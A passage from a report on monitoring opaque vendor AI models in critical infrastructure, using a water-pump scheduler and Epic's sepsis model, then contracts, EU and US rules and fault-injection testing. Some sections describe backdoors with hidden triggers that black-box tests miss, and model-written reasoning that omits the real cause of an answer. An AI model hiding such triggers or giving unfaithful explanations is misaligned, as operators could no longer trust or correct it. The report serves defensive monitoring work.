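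The hash covers only the files that the company includes. A new graphics driver or a different configuration file can change the schedules even if the weights match, so the company should hash those files too and still run a short replay after every software update. It should keep the recorded hashes on a separate computer, where someone who replaces the model cannot also replace the hashes. If the product is sealed, the vendor has to provide a way to read the hash. A matching hash also does not protect against drift.

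Cai and colleagues describe a similar check for hosted models. Some processors can run software in a protected area and produce signed evidence of which code and weights they loaded. In a test with a small Llama model and 64 simultaneous requests, this protection reduced tokens per second by less than 3% but increased the time to the first token by 16%. The operator then has to trust the chip maker instead of the vendor's word. The vendor must agree to use such hardware and provide a hash of the approved model for comparison.

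## What cannot be learned from a vendor model's inputs and outputs

A replay test compares a model's answers only on the inputs the water company chooses. If the scheduler has a fault that only an unusual input triggers, the company can monitor it carefully for years and see nothing wrong. A monitor with access only to inputs and outputs can never detect some of these faults and takes longer to find others.

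### Two models with the same record

Imagine two versions of the pump scheduler. Version A works correctly. Version B is identical except that it starts every pump at once when the temperature falls below −15°C. If the site has not been that cold since the company installed the scheduler, both versions would have produced the same log.

Any monitor that uses this log must give the same result for both versions, so it either raises a false alarm about version A or misses the fault in version B. Better statistics can't help, because the data contain no difference between the versions. The outputs will differ on the first very cold night, and a check on each schedule could then stop version B before the pumps start. Until that night, the company cannot know that the fault is there.

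Many AI components also vary their answers at random, so a monitor has to compare probabilities. *Distinguishing Hidden Markov Chains* (Kiefer and Sistla, 2016) studies systems that move at random between hidden internal states and emit a visible signal from each. A monitor reads one sequence of signals and decides which of two known systems produced it. If the two systems are equally likely to produce any given sequence, the monitor can only guess, no matter how many times it restarts and observes the system.

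Some systems that differ in their probabilities can't be told apart reliably from a single run. Suppose a healthy scheduler chooses between two pump orders when it starts up, picks the first order nine times in ten, and then keeps to its choice. A faulty one also keeps to its choice but picks each order half the time. If the scheduler is using the first order, watching it for a year provides no more evidence than watching it for a day, but restarting it 50 times in a test mode would almost certainly show whether it is faulty.

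For all other pairs, the chance of a wrong verdict falls exponentially with the number of observations. Kiefer and Sistla's bound implies that if a certain number of observations limits that chance to 1%, twice as many limit it to 0.01%. But their monitor has an exact description of both systems. The water company has no such description of the vendor's model or of a fault it has never seen, so its verdicts will usually be less reliable.

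### How many trials a rare fault needs

Suppose 1 input in 10,000 triggers a fault. The chance that the fault does not appear in n independent, representative trials is

(1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

This falls to 5% when n is about 30,000, so the company needs that many trials for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. The number of trials needed is roughly three divided by the fault rate. At one schedule an hour, 30,000 trials take nearly three and a half years. If 40 tanks use the same model, they take about a month, although a storm that affects all 40 tanks at once provides less evidence than 40 separate storms.

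By the same approximation, if the company checks 700 representative schedules and finds no bad ones, it can be 95% confident only that the fault rate is below about 0.43%. At that rate, the scheduler could still produce a bad schedule every ten days.

The company's checks also have to detect the fault. If they detect only half of the bad schedules, the company needs about 60,000 trials instead of 30,000.

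The company needs far fewer trials if it guesses the trigger. Suppose 1% of schedules are for storms, and the scheduler gets 1 storm schedule in 100 wrong and all the others right. The overall fault rate is 1 in 10,000, but a test that uses only storm inputs needs about 300 trials instead of about 30,000. A planted trigger, or backdoor, is much harder to guess because the attacker can pick one that nobody would think to test. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that tests limited to inputs and outputs are unreliable for finding backdoors and other failures that ordinary test sets miss.

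The worst behaviour found in such tests is therefore only a lower bound on the worst the model can do, as *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) points out. The paper notes that there are far more possible strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe, so nobody can try every input to a language model. The company could test a small predictive model with four or five inputs more thoroughly, by trying a fine grid of values, if the vendor provided a fast test mode.

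### How limited access costs time

Even when a fault does affect the outputs, an operator without internal access may need longer to notice it. The data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, states that discarding data cannot increase the divergence between faulty and normal behaviour:

D(outputs) ≤ D(outputs and internals)

The difference between the two sides is the evidence that the internals add once the outputs are known. The best achievable detection delay is roughly ln(γ) / D, so a smaller divergence D means a longer delay.

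Suppose the scheduler's commands alone provide 0.05 units of evidence a minute, and the commands and internal signals together provide 0.5. A monitor that takes one sample a minute and allows one false alarm in 30 days would detect the fault after about 213 minutes without internal access and 21 minutes with it. If the fault adds 1 cubic metre a minute to the net inflow, the last metre of the tank fills in 200 minutes, so the alarm would usually come too late without internal access and in plenty of time with it.

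These values are illustrative, and the company can also get the faster alarm from its own inflow monitor. A surplus of 1 cubic metre a minute is one standard deviation of the net inflow, so this monitor also collects 0.5 units of evidence a minute. In this example, it works as well as internal access and needs no permission from the vendor.

Internal signals may also add nothing. In a model with fixed settings, the weights and inputs fully determine the activations. If a gauge freezes or the pattern of demand changes while the model stays the same, the activations contain no evidence beyond what is in the inputs, which the company already records. This limit describes only the best possible monitor. A real monitor may find the evidence more easily in the activations, because the model has already condensed many readings into a few patterns, but it has to learn which of thousands of activations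 matter. Anthropic had full access to its own models in 2025 and still took about a month to recognise that some of their answers had got worse.

### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals in the United States provide the best-documented case of operators checking an opaque vendor model. Epic Systems, a large supplier of health-record software, sells a proprietary model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that can damage the organs. The model calculates a score every 15 minutes, and staff receive an alert when it reaches a threshold.

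Researchers usually judge such a model by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the scores with the records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63.

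At an alert threshold of 6, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%), according to *External Validation*. The model still raised alerts in 18% of all stays, and only about one in eight of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

Much of the gap came from the definition of sepsis. University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic developed the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and counted the onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognised. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition that mattered less to hospitals and patients.

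The researchers found the problem from the model's scores and the patients' records, without examining its internals. However, the study used data from 2018 and 2019 and appeared in June 2021, after hundreds of hospitals had installed the model. A clear description of the training data could have raised the same doubt before installation. The weights would have been less useful, because they could have shown that antibiotic orders affected the score, but not how Epic had decided which patients had sepsis.

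In April 2020, more than a year before the study appeared, the University of Michigan hospital's AI committee had switched the model off because it was raising spurious alerts. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, attribute the decision to the COVID-19 pandemic, which changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis.

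Nurses were the first to notice a problem with the sepsis alerts at one hospital, which paused them three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reports the pause and compares the third week before each health system's first case with the fourth week of the outbreak. Across the 24 hospitals, the number of patients fell by 35% between those weeks, while daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

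That share had already reached 15% a week earlier, so counting alerts might have warned Michigan earlier if its own figures followed the average. But the count could not show whether the model had failed. Hospitals had cancelled elective operations, which left them with sicker patients on average, and an accurate model would also have flagged a larger share of patients. The researchers did not measure accuracy. The hospital did not need to settle the question before acting, because its staff could look for sepsis without the model.

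### What the second version changed

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which combines many small decision trees and can be tuned to each hospital's records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 patient visits in four health systems.

| Version | Who measured it | Where | AUC |
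|---|---|---|---|
| First | Epic | Vendor's information sheet | 0.76–0.83 |
| First | Wong, Otles and colleagues | University of Michigan | 0.63 |
| First | Wong, Currey and colleagues | Four health systems | 0.65–0.84 |
| Second | Epic | Three sites | 0.83–0.86 |
| Second | Wong, Currey and colleagues | Four health systems | 0.82–0.92 |

Epic's figures for the second version held up well, and that version did better than the first at all four health systems. The 2021 study does not show that a vendor's figures are always inflated. Results for the first version also varied widely in outside studies, with AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

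Even with good average performance, each hospital has to choose its own alert threshold. To catch 60% of sepsis cases with the second version, Michigan would need a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta would need 37. At thresholds chosen this way, only 13% to 26% of the patients with alerts had sepsis. The AUC also depends on how the model is tested. Its range fell to between 0.75 and 0.86 when the researchers judged every score separately by whether sepsis followed within four hours.

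Epic also recommends disregarding scores from the first hour if no blood count is available. At Michigan, the study excluded 30% of sepsis cases for this reason, so a threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases catches only about 42% of all sepsis cases. The researchers add that clinicians may have ordered more tests and antibiotics in response to alerts. Because the study used those orders to identify sepsis, this would make the model look more accurate.

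More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, compared with 95 organisations, representing 731 hospitals, on the second.

### Whether a fallback makes internal access unnecessary

Casper and colleagues argue that rigorous assessment requires more than querying a model. Assessors who see only inputs and outputs cannot examine a model separately from the filters around it, and their results depend on which inputs they choose. A developer who knows the test can also adjust the model to pass it. With internal access, assessors can search for failures more efficiently and study the mechanism behind them. Casper and colleagues also recommend "outside-the-box" access to documentation, training data and the developer's own test results. Hospitals lacked this access when they bought Epic's first model.

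Google took the opposite view while lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, claiming that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than access to its source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes a more moderate position, treating input/output access as the minimum for an informative audit and leaving open when auditors need more. It adds that such tests have the advantage of showing how the system behaves in practice. An auditor who inspects a set of weights cannot be sure that the vendor uses the same weights to answer customers.

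These arguments concern audits. A control engineer might object that an operator doesn't need to understand the model, because a trusted monitor and fallback controller, as in the Simplex architecture, can keep the process safe whatever the model does.

The engineer is right about faults that push the process towards a physical limit. An automatic cut-off at 4.2 m stops the tank from overflowing whether the cause is a bad update, a false input or a hidden fault that appears only below −15°C. It protects against faults that even a careful inspection of the model might miss. The cut-off needs a reliable gauge and a valve that closes in time, but the company can test both without the vendor.

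Slow drift may never trigger an alarm. Suppose the scheduler's forecasts gradually get worse and it uses 8% more electricity, while the water stays within its limits of 2.0 and 3.5 m. Switching to a fallback that uses 12% more electricity than the scheduler originally did would only raise the bill. Access to the model's internals wouldn't help much either, because the model has not changed. The company can find this fault by tracking the electricity used per cubic metre pumped, and then ask the vendor to retrain the model.

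Bad advice is a more serious problem for the engineer's argument. A hospital has no equivalent of the tank's float switch, so no automatic safeguard responds when a model gives a sick patient a low score. Clinicians have to recognise sepsis without an alarm. In the 2021 validation, the model identified 183 patients, 7% of all those with sepsis, who had not received antibiotics in time. It could have helped some patients, but a hospital that relied on it would have missed many more. The best protection is to check the advice against what later happened to patients, and information about the training data shows what to check first.

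The case for internal access is strongest when the operator needs a diagnosis. Once the water company has disconnected a faulty scheduler, it may have to wait for the vendor to find the cause. If the fallback costs an extra $200 a day at each of 40 tanks, a 30-day wait costs $240,000. Internal access could shorten that wait, but only for someone with the skills to use it, and most water companies would need an outside specialist. Anthropic's engineers had both the access and the skills, and still never reproduced one of their 2025 faults on one of the affected models.

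Internal access is also valuable when many sites depend on the same model. Each site's fallback can protect that site, but local checks find a common fault slowly. Pew's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* noted after the 2021 study that Epic's tool had not needed review by the US Food and Drug Administration and that no formal system monitored its safety or performance across sites. Without such a system, each hospital had to notice changes in the alerts itself.

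A test at one site does not show how well a model will perform at others. The Epic sepsis model performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. If operators pooled their results, they could find rare faults and differences between sites sooner. They could also share the cost of one auditor with internal access, which few could justify alone.

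The water company should therefore pay for a trusted gauge and a tested fallback before paying for access to the model's weights. A hospital that buys an advisory model has no physical limit to rely on, so it should first review the vendor's definitions and training data, then test the model on its own patients.

### Explanations and visible reasoning

A vendor that refuses internal access may instead offer explanations, such as a list of the inputs that most affected an answer or a written account of the model's reasoning. CISA and its partners leave open whether such techniques are adequate for operational technology, but they still advise operators to request clear documentation of how an AI system reached its output and to explore models that people can interpret. They distinguish explainability, which concerns the reasons for a single decision, from transparency, which concerns how the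 whole system works.

An explanation is faithful if it gives the real reason for the output. Casper and colleagues warn that explanations built only from inputs and outputs are often unreliable. An explanation written by the model is itself an output, so it has the same limits. Version B of the scheduler could give the same sensible explanations as version A until the first very cold night.

The company can test explanations by changing the inputs. Suppose the scheduler's explanation for delaying pumping until 10 p.m. is that electricity is cheaper then. The company can replay the input with a constant price. If the schedule stays the same, the price was not the deciding factor. If it changes, the price mattered, though other factors may have too. Even if 100 representative explanations pass this test, up to about 3% could still be false.

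Language models can also write out their reasoning before they answer, but that reasoning may omit the real cause of the answer. Suppose an agent recommends repairing pump 4 and cites its vibration readings. The company could add a note to the input saying the maintenance manager would prefer to postpone the work. If the agent now recommends waiting but still mentions only the vibration, its reasoning has left out the note's influence. The company should run each version several times, because the recommendation might have changed by chance.

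The log of tool calls provides a separate check because it shows whether the agent requested the readings it cites. This check cannot uncover every omission, and Rao and colleagues list identifying deceptive behaviour as one of the challenges of monitoring deployed AI systems.

A model that is easy to explain does not necessarily predict well. Epic's first sepsis model was a form of logistic regression, which calculates risk from a weighted sum of its inputs. The second version is harder to interpret but predicted sepsis better at every hospital system in the 2026 study.

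Explanations are most useful when staff can check them against another source. If the scheduler's explanation gives the water level as 2.1 m and the trusted gauge reads 3.1 m, staff have found a bad input, whether or not the rest of the explanation is faithful. An explanation they cannot check is a poor reason to approve a schedule that looks wrong.

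## Getting information from vendors through contracts and law

The water company can't learn from its own records what data the vendor used to train the scheduler, or whether another customer found a fault in it last week. Only the vendor can supply this information, and it may have no reason to share it unless a contract or a law requires it. The company has the most influence before it signs a contract, because the vendor knows that replacing a scheduler that already runs 40 tanks is expensive.

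### What the official guidance asks of vendors

CISA and its partners advise operators to negotiate contracts that spell out a product's AI features. Vendors should also provide a software bill of materials (SBOM), an inventory of the product's components, and say where the product's AI models run. They should disclose any indication they find that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. The contract should say how the vendor may use the operator's data and when the operator can switch AI features off. For cloud services, the agencies also want clauses on incident response and audit.

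The agencies set a usefully low threshold for warnings, since an "indication" is enough and the vendor can't wait for a full diagnosis, but they set no deadline. They also don't ask vendors for logs, version identifiers, notice of model changes or the option of returning to an earlier version. The agencies do tell operators to keep logs, but an operator can't record what happens on a vendor's servers. A water company that copied the agencies' demands into its contract would have no clear right to know that the vendor had replaced the model.

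Public bodies in the EU have a fuller starting point in the updated model clauses for buying AI that a network of public buyers published in March 2025. The clauses turn many requirements of the EU's AI Act into obligations that the supplier owes the buyer. They are voluntary, and a utility that used them would still have to set its own periods for notice and rollback.

Financial firms have some of these rights by law, while a water company has to negotiate for all of them. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, prescribes terms for financial firms' contracts with technology suppliers. If a service supports a critical or important function, the supplier must give notice of developments that could materially affect it, accept inspections and audits, and keep the service running for a transition period when the contract ends.

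### Contract terms and the gaps they close

The objections in this table are ones an operator can expect, and most have some merit.

| Term | Monitoring gap it closes | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|
| Logs in a stated format | The operator can't see steps that run on the vendor's servers | Logs may reveal trade secrets or other customers' data |
| Version identifier with each answer | A new model can answer under the old name | It reveals how the vendor routes requests |
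| Notice of changes | A replay test can miss a change that affects only rare inputs | Notice delays urgent security fixes |
| Rollback period | The operator needs time to test a new version | Running two versions costs money, and the old one may be insecure |
| Incident notice within a stated time | The vendor may see a fault first, at another customer | Early reports may be wrong and create liability |
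| On-site operation | A hosted model can change or disappear without warning | Someone could copy the weights, and support costs more |
| Right to disable AI features | The operator may depend on the vendor for containment | Other functions may rely on the AI |
| Audit | Outputs alone don't reveal some faults | Auditors may see trade secrets or other customers' data |
| Component inventory | The operator doesn't know which outside models it relies on | The list could help attackers and competitors |

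A vendor can often give the operator the information it needs without disclosing what the vendor wants to protect. If the scheduler's vendor refuses to disclose the hidden instructions that accompany each request, it could log a cryptographic hash of them instead, which would show the water company when the instructions had changed but not what they contained. A version identifier should likewise cover the weights, their precision, the instructions and the filters.

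Logs from a system like this one take up too little space for storage to be a strong objection to keeping them. If each hourly schedule and its inputs take up 10 kilobytes, the logs for one tank come to less than 90 megabytes a year. The company should ask the vendor to keep its part of the logs for two years, so that it can compare one winter with the next and still have the evidence if it notices a fault late.

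The rollback period should depend on how long the company needs to test a new version. Suppose 4% of schedules are for storms, and the company wants to see 40 storm schedules in shadow mode before it trusts the new model. At one schedule an hour, this takes about 1,000 hours, or six weeks, so a 30-day rollback period would end too early. Running all 40 tanks on their fallbacks for those six weeks, at an extra $200 a day each, would cost $336,000, so the company could offer the vendor a substantial fee to keep the old version available. For urgent security fixes, the contract could let the vendor act immediately if it tells the company the same day.

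Contracts should set a deadline for incident notice that runs from the first indication of a fault. If the deadline ran only from confirmation of the cause, the contract would permit delays like the 29 days in the Medicare case. Vendors should also report faults at other customers' sites, which they can do without naming the customers.

A company with the right to disable a product's AI features should be able to do so from its own control room, without the vendor's website or help desk, and the rest of the product should keep working. The company can test the off switch before it accepts the product.

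The component inventory needs more detail than an ordinary software bill of materials (SBOM) may provide. CISA and its partners note that the minimum contents of an SBOM are the same for AI as for other software, although a G7 cybersecurity group has discussed additions for AI. The company should therefore ask for the name, version, supplier and host of every model in the product. If one of those suppliers announces an incident, the company can check within minutes whether its scheduler depends on the affected model.

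Audit rights are the hardest contract term to obtain. DORA allows a financial firm and its supplier to agree on another form of assurance if an inspection would affect other customers' rights. Utilities and vendors could make a similar compromise, in which an independent auditor examines the model under a confidentiality agreement and reports only the conclusions. Several utilities could share the cost.

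The company also has information to protect. CISA and its partners warn that operating data may contain intellectual property and that a model trained on that data may retain it. The contract can let the vendor use the company's logs to diagnose faults but not to train models.

A small utility that buys a standard hosted service may have to accept the vendor's terms unchanged. If it can negotiate only a few changes, it should ask first for the right to disable the AI, which it needs for containment, and then for version identifiers, notice of changes and notice of incidents. Even a good contract only entitles the utility to claim compensation after the vendor breaches it. The utility still needs replay tests to check that the vendor announces its changes, and a fallback for when the vendor doesn't.

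### Whether the EU AI Act covers the pump scheduler

The AI Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act calls the vendor a "provider" and an organisation that uses the system, such as an infrastructure operator, a "deployer".

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems used solely for non-safety purposes, such as optimising performance or automating a service, do not qualify unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

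The scheduler's vendor could say that the definition doesn't cover its product because the product's purpose is to save electricity. The water company could reply that the definition applies whatever the vendor intended, because a bad schedule might flood a street or leave fire hydrants without pressure. An independent cut-off could weaken the company's argument, because a scheduler that can't overfill the tank is less dangerous when it fails. The two sides should agree on the classification in writing before the purchase, since nearly all of the company's rights under the Act depend on it.

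AI in medical devices can be high-risk under product law. Railways, aviation and, since the 2026 amendments, machinery have their own legislation, and the EU is to add similar requirements to it. A maintenance adviser like the one in Rio would probably fall outside the definition in Europe, unless a missed warning could endanger someone.

### What the vendor and the operator must do

| Article | Duty | Who has it |
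|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system automatically records relevant events throughout its lifetime | Vendor |
| 13 | Instructions state the system's accuracy, limitations and known risks, and how to collect and interpret the logs | Vendor |
| 14 | People can disregard or override the output and stop the system safely | Vendor |
| 25(4) | A written agreement sets out the information and technical access that a supplier gives the vendor | Vendor and its suppliers |
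| 26 | Trained staff oversee the system; the operator monitors it, keeps the logs it controls for at least six months, and suspends use if it finds a risk | Operator |
| 72 | The vendor collects and analyses data on performance in service | Vendor |
| 73 | The vendor reports serious incidents to the authorities | Vendor |

Under Article 26, an operator that has reason to think that using an AI system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must tell the vendor and the authorities without undue delay and suspend use. A water company with no fallback could comply only by cutting off the inflow to its tank, so in practice the duty to suspend requires a working fallback.

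The supplier agreements benefit the operator only indirectly. If the scheduler's vendor builds on another company's model, the vendor must obtain the information it needs to comply, but the water company is not a party to that agreement. If the operator itself becomes the provider, for example by substantially modifying a high-risk system or by turning an ordinary forecasting product into a safety component, the original vendor must give it technical documentation, information about known failure modes and targeted technical access for testing. The operator also takes on all the provider's duties. The original vendor can avoid the obligation to share information and access by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system.

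The amendments also introduced fines for breaching these cooperation duties. By 2 September 2027, the Commission must publish guidance, with a voluntary template, on the vendor's plan for monitoring its product in service.

### When the duties begin

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the amending regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and would enter into force three days later. The regulation postponed the duties for safety components in critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council attribute the delay mainly to late technical standards and national authorities that were not yet ready.

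The new date applies to the rules on which systems are high-risk, what those systems must do, and what vendors and operators owe each other. It does not apply to Articles 72 and 73, so the requirements for vendor monitoring and incident reporting formally took effect on 2 August 2026. But these articles cover only high-risk systems, and the rules that define such systems don't apply yet, so an authority probably couldn't enforce Article 73 against the scheduler's vendor before December 2027.

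Older products can remain exempt for much longer. A vendor that lawfully sells one unit of a scheduler before the new date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. That condition gives the vendor a reason to describe its updates as minor. The main exception is for systems intended for use by public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030. A water company that buys an exempt scheduler in 2029 may have none of the rights in the table, but it can avoid this problem by writing the Act's requirements into the contract, regardless of when the vendor first sold the product.

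### The two-day deadline for serious disruption

A fault can be reportable under the AI Act even if no attack caused it. The Act's definition of a serious incident, quoted in the European Commission's draft guidance (2025), includes a malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. It also covers malfunctions that lead to death or to serious harm to health, property or the environment.

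Indirect harm also includes harm caused when a person follows an AI system's bad advice. Standard Intelligence's *Serious incident reporting* gives the example of an incorrect medical analysis that leads a doctor to make a decision that harms a patient. An advisory system would therefore not be exempt from the rule just because a person made the final choice.

The vendor must report as soon as it establishes a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the AI and the harm. The deadlines range from two to fifteen days, according to the law firm Jones Walker (2025). Article 73(3) sets the two-day limit for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, counted from when the vendor or, where applicable, the operator becomes aware of it. The limit is ten days for a death and fifteen for most other cases.

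The word "irreversible" narrows the two-day rule considerably. If the scheduler shuts off a district's water for three hours and supply then returns to normal, the disruption may be serious but is probably not irreversible. If the overflow wrecks a pumping station, the disruption is more likely to qualify. The scheduler could also cause many near misses without the vendor having to report any of them as serious incidents.

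Makers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which the EU AI Act treats as posing "systemic risk", report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office under a separate scheme. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists deadlines of two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. An operator whose agent runs on such a model would not automatically receive these reports.

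### Incident-reporting rules for operators

Operators also have to report incidents themselves, mostly under rules written for cybersecurity. These rules differ on whether a faulty model counts as an incident if nobody broke into the system.

In the EU, the European Parliament and Council's *NIS 2 Directive* (2022) applies through national laws to sectors including energy, transport, water, health and digital infrastructure. It defines an incident by its effect on data or on services that depend on network and information systems, so an accidental failure can count. Operators must state in their first warning whether they suspect a malicious act, which implies that other incidents are reportable too. They have to report an incident only if it is significant, for instance because it could severely disrupt the service.

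Suppose the scheduler floods a street at 2:00 on Monday morning and staff learn of it at 2:20. If the incident is significant, the company must send an early warning by 2:20 on Tuesday morning, a fuller notification by 2:20 on Thursday morning, and a final report within a month of that notification. The duty to report is less clear if every computer kept working and only the schedule was bad, because the authority would have to accept that the fault compromised data or a service as the directive defines it.

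Financial firms report under DORA instead, within time limits set by *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025). A bank's first notification is due within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and normally no later than 24 hours after the bank became aware of it. A fraud filter that crashes and blocks card payments would probably qualify. It is unclear whether a filter that gradually misses more fraud would, because the systems still work and nobody can say when the incident began.

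In the United States, the main general rule on reporting cyber incidents is not yet in force. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) of 2022 required CISA to write the rule, and CISA estimated that the proposed version would cover about 316,000 organisations (Mondaq, *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer*, 2026). On 10 November, Mascellino reported that the final rule had been under White House review since 1 October (*CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026). Until it takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

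Under the proposed CIRCIA rule, an operator would have 72 hours to report a covered incident after it reasonably believed one had occurred. The central condition, quoted in National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026), is that the incident jeopardises a system or its information "without lawful authority". A vendor that installs a bad update under its contract has lawful authority, so a model fault that involved no intruder would probably not be covered. The final rule could still change the details.

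Voluntary reporting has a similar focus. According to Mascellino, CISA's new reporting form asks whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking or an insider threat. None of these categories covers a faulty update from an honest vendor. CISA uses reports from the form to warn other potential targets, but operators can't expect a warning about a faulty scheduler if nobody reported it.

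CIP-008 requires North American grid operators to report certain cybersecurity incidents within an hour of determining that they are reportable, but it concerns malicious or suspicious events. EOP-004 covers events such as a large loss of electricity supply, whatever the cause, so it could apply to a blackout caused by a faulty model.

| Rule | What starts the clock | First report due | Faulty model without an intrusion |
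|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | Awareness of a significant incident | 24 hours | Can count |
| DORA | Classification as a major incident | 4 hours, and normally within 24 hours of awareness | Probably counts if systems or services fail |
| CIRCIA (proposed) | Reasonable belief that a covered incident occurred | 72 hours | Probably doesn't count |
| CIP-008 | Determination that the incident is reportable | 1 hour | Doesn't count |
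| EOP-004 | Recognition that an event meets a threshold | 24 hours, or the end of the next business day if later | Counts if the effect is large enough |

These reporting deadlines all start when the operator learns of a fault. If a vendor hides a fault for a month, the operator's deadline starts a month late, and if the operator never notices the fault, it doesn't have to report it. The water company should therefore give the vendor a shorter deadline than its own. If the company has 24 hours to warn the authorities, it might require the vendor to send known facts and the relevant logs within four hours of a request.

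### NIST's unfinished profile

The critical-infrastructure profile that NIST announced in April could eventually help with these negotiations. Sheh and Stanley intend it to help operators explain their requirements to developers and others in the supply chain. Their examples include diagnostic assistants that use AI bills of materials to give traceable reasons for their recommendations, and plant-monitoring systems that check whether conditions have moved outside the range in which the systems were verified.

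In early June 2026, the web page with Sheh and Stanley's note still had no draft of the profile, and the note sets no publication date. The profile will extend a voluntary framework, so even the finished version would not require vendors to disclose anything. It could still save small utilities a good deal of work if vendors came to accept its wording as standard.

### What the rules do not give an operator

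None of these rules gives an ordinary operator a right to inspect a model's weights or activations. DORA's audit rights come closest, but they cover the supplier's service and don't guarantee access to a model's internals. The AI Act gives that kind of access to public authorities instead. Under Article 74, they can examine a high-risk system's documentation and training data, and they can demand its source code if other ways of checking compliance have failed or are insufficient. An operator can report its suspicions to an authority but can't force the authority to investigate or share its findings.

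The Act also does not give the operator a general right to advance notice of every model change. The vendor's instructions must describe the changes it planned when it first assessed the system, but these may not include later retraining. No rule in the table requires a vendor to keep the old version available. The Act gives people affected by certain AI decisions a right to an explanation, but this right does not cover safety components in critical infrastructure.

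The legal deadlines are too long for reports to help contain a fault. Even the fastest report under the AI Act may arrive two days after a tank has overflowed, and it goes to an authority rather than to the control room. These reports can still help other operators and the investigators looking for the cause.

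## Testing whether the monitoring works

Even if a vendor meets every term of its contract, the water company's own monitor can miss a bad schedule. The company has to test the monitor to find out whether it does, starting with tests that can't disturb the tank and leaving those that involve real pumps and staff until last.

### Past data, then live data

The company first runs old records through the monitor and notes when it would have raised an alarm. Unlike a replay test, which checks the vendor's model, this tests the monitor itself. A computer can process a year of readings in minutes, so the company can compare several alarm thresholds in an afternoon. It should choose the threshold on one part of the records and check it on another, because a threshold nearly always looks good on the data used to choose it. The records also need to keep their original gaps and delays. If the database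 has filled in missing readings, the test leaves out the moments when the monitor is most likely to fail.

Old records contain few serious faults, but they may contain real response times. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) points out that process plants log what staff do after an alarm but rarely analyse these logs.

Next, the monitor runs on live data without authority to act, while the existing alarms stay in force. Someone reviews each alarm it would have raised. This test mainly measures false alarms. If the monitor raises no false alarms in 90 days, the company can be 95% confident that the average time between them is at least 30 days, since a monitor that averaged one every 30 days would go 90 days without one only about 5% of the time.

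### Injecting faults on a test rig

Live data may contain no dangerous fault for months, so the company has to create faults on a test rig. A suitable rig has a real controller, gauge and valve, with a computer simulating the water. *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* (2025) describes a similar rig for cars, with a real control unit connected to a simulated vehicle. The researchers record a fault-free "golden run", then distort a signal such as the speed reading and compare the two runs. On the tank rig, the comparison would show the minute when a false gauge reading began to affect the water level.

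*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) injects seven kinds of detectable fault into AI agents, including timeouts, malformed outputs, outdated information and contradictory evidence. It tests wrong but plausible outputs separately, because they cause no ordinary error. It also uses the same random seeds for every method, so no method gets an easier set of faults. The water company should do the same when it compares two monitors.

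The timing of a fault matters as much as its type. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) injects faults just before critical decisions and checks whether the monitor reacts while the vehicle can still recover. A schedule that leaves the tank at 2.2 m is harmless at midnight but causes a shortage just before the evening peak.

A separate program should inject the faults and record each one, so that testers can tell whether a monitor that raised no alert missed a fault or had none to detect. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) does this for agents by placing interceptors between the agent and its tools and logging the type and location of every fault.

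### Rehearsing containment with staff

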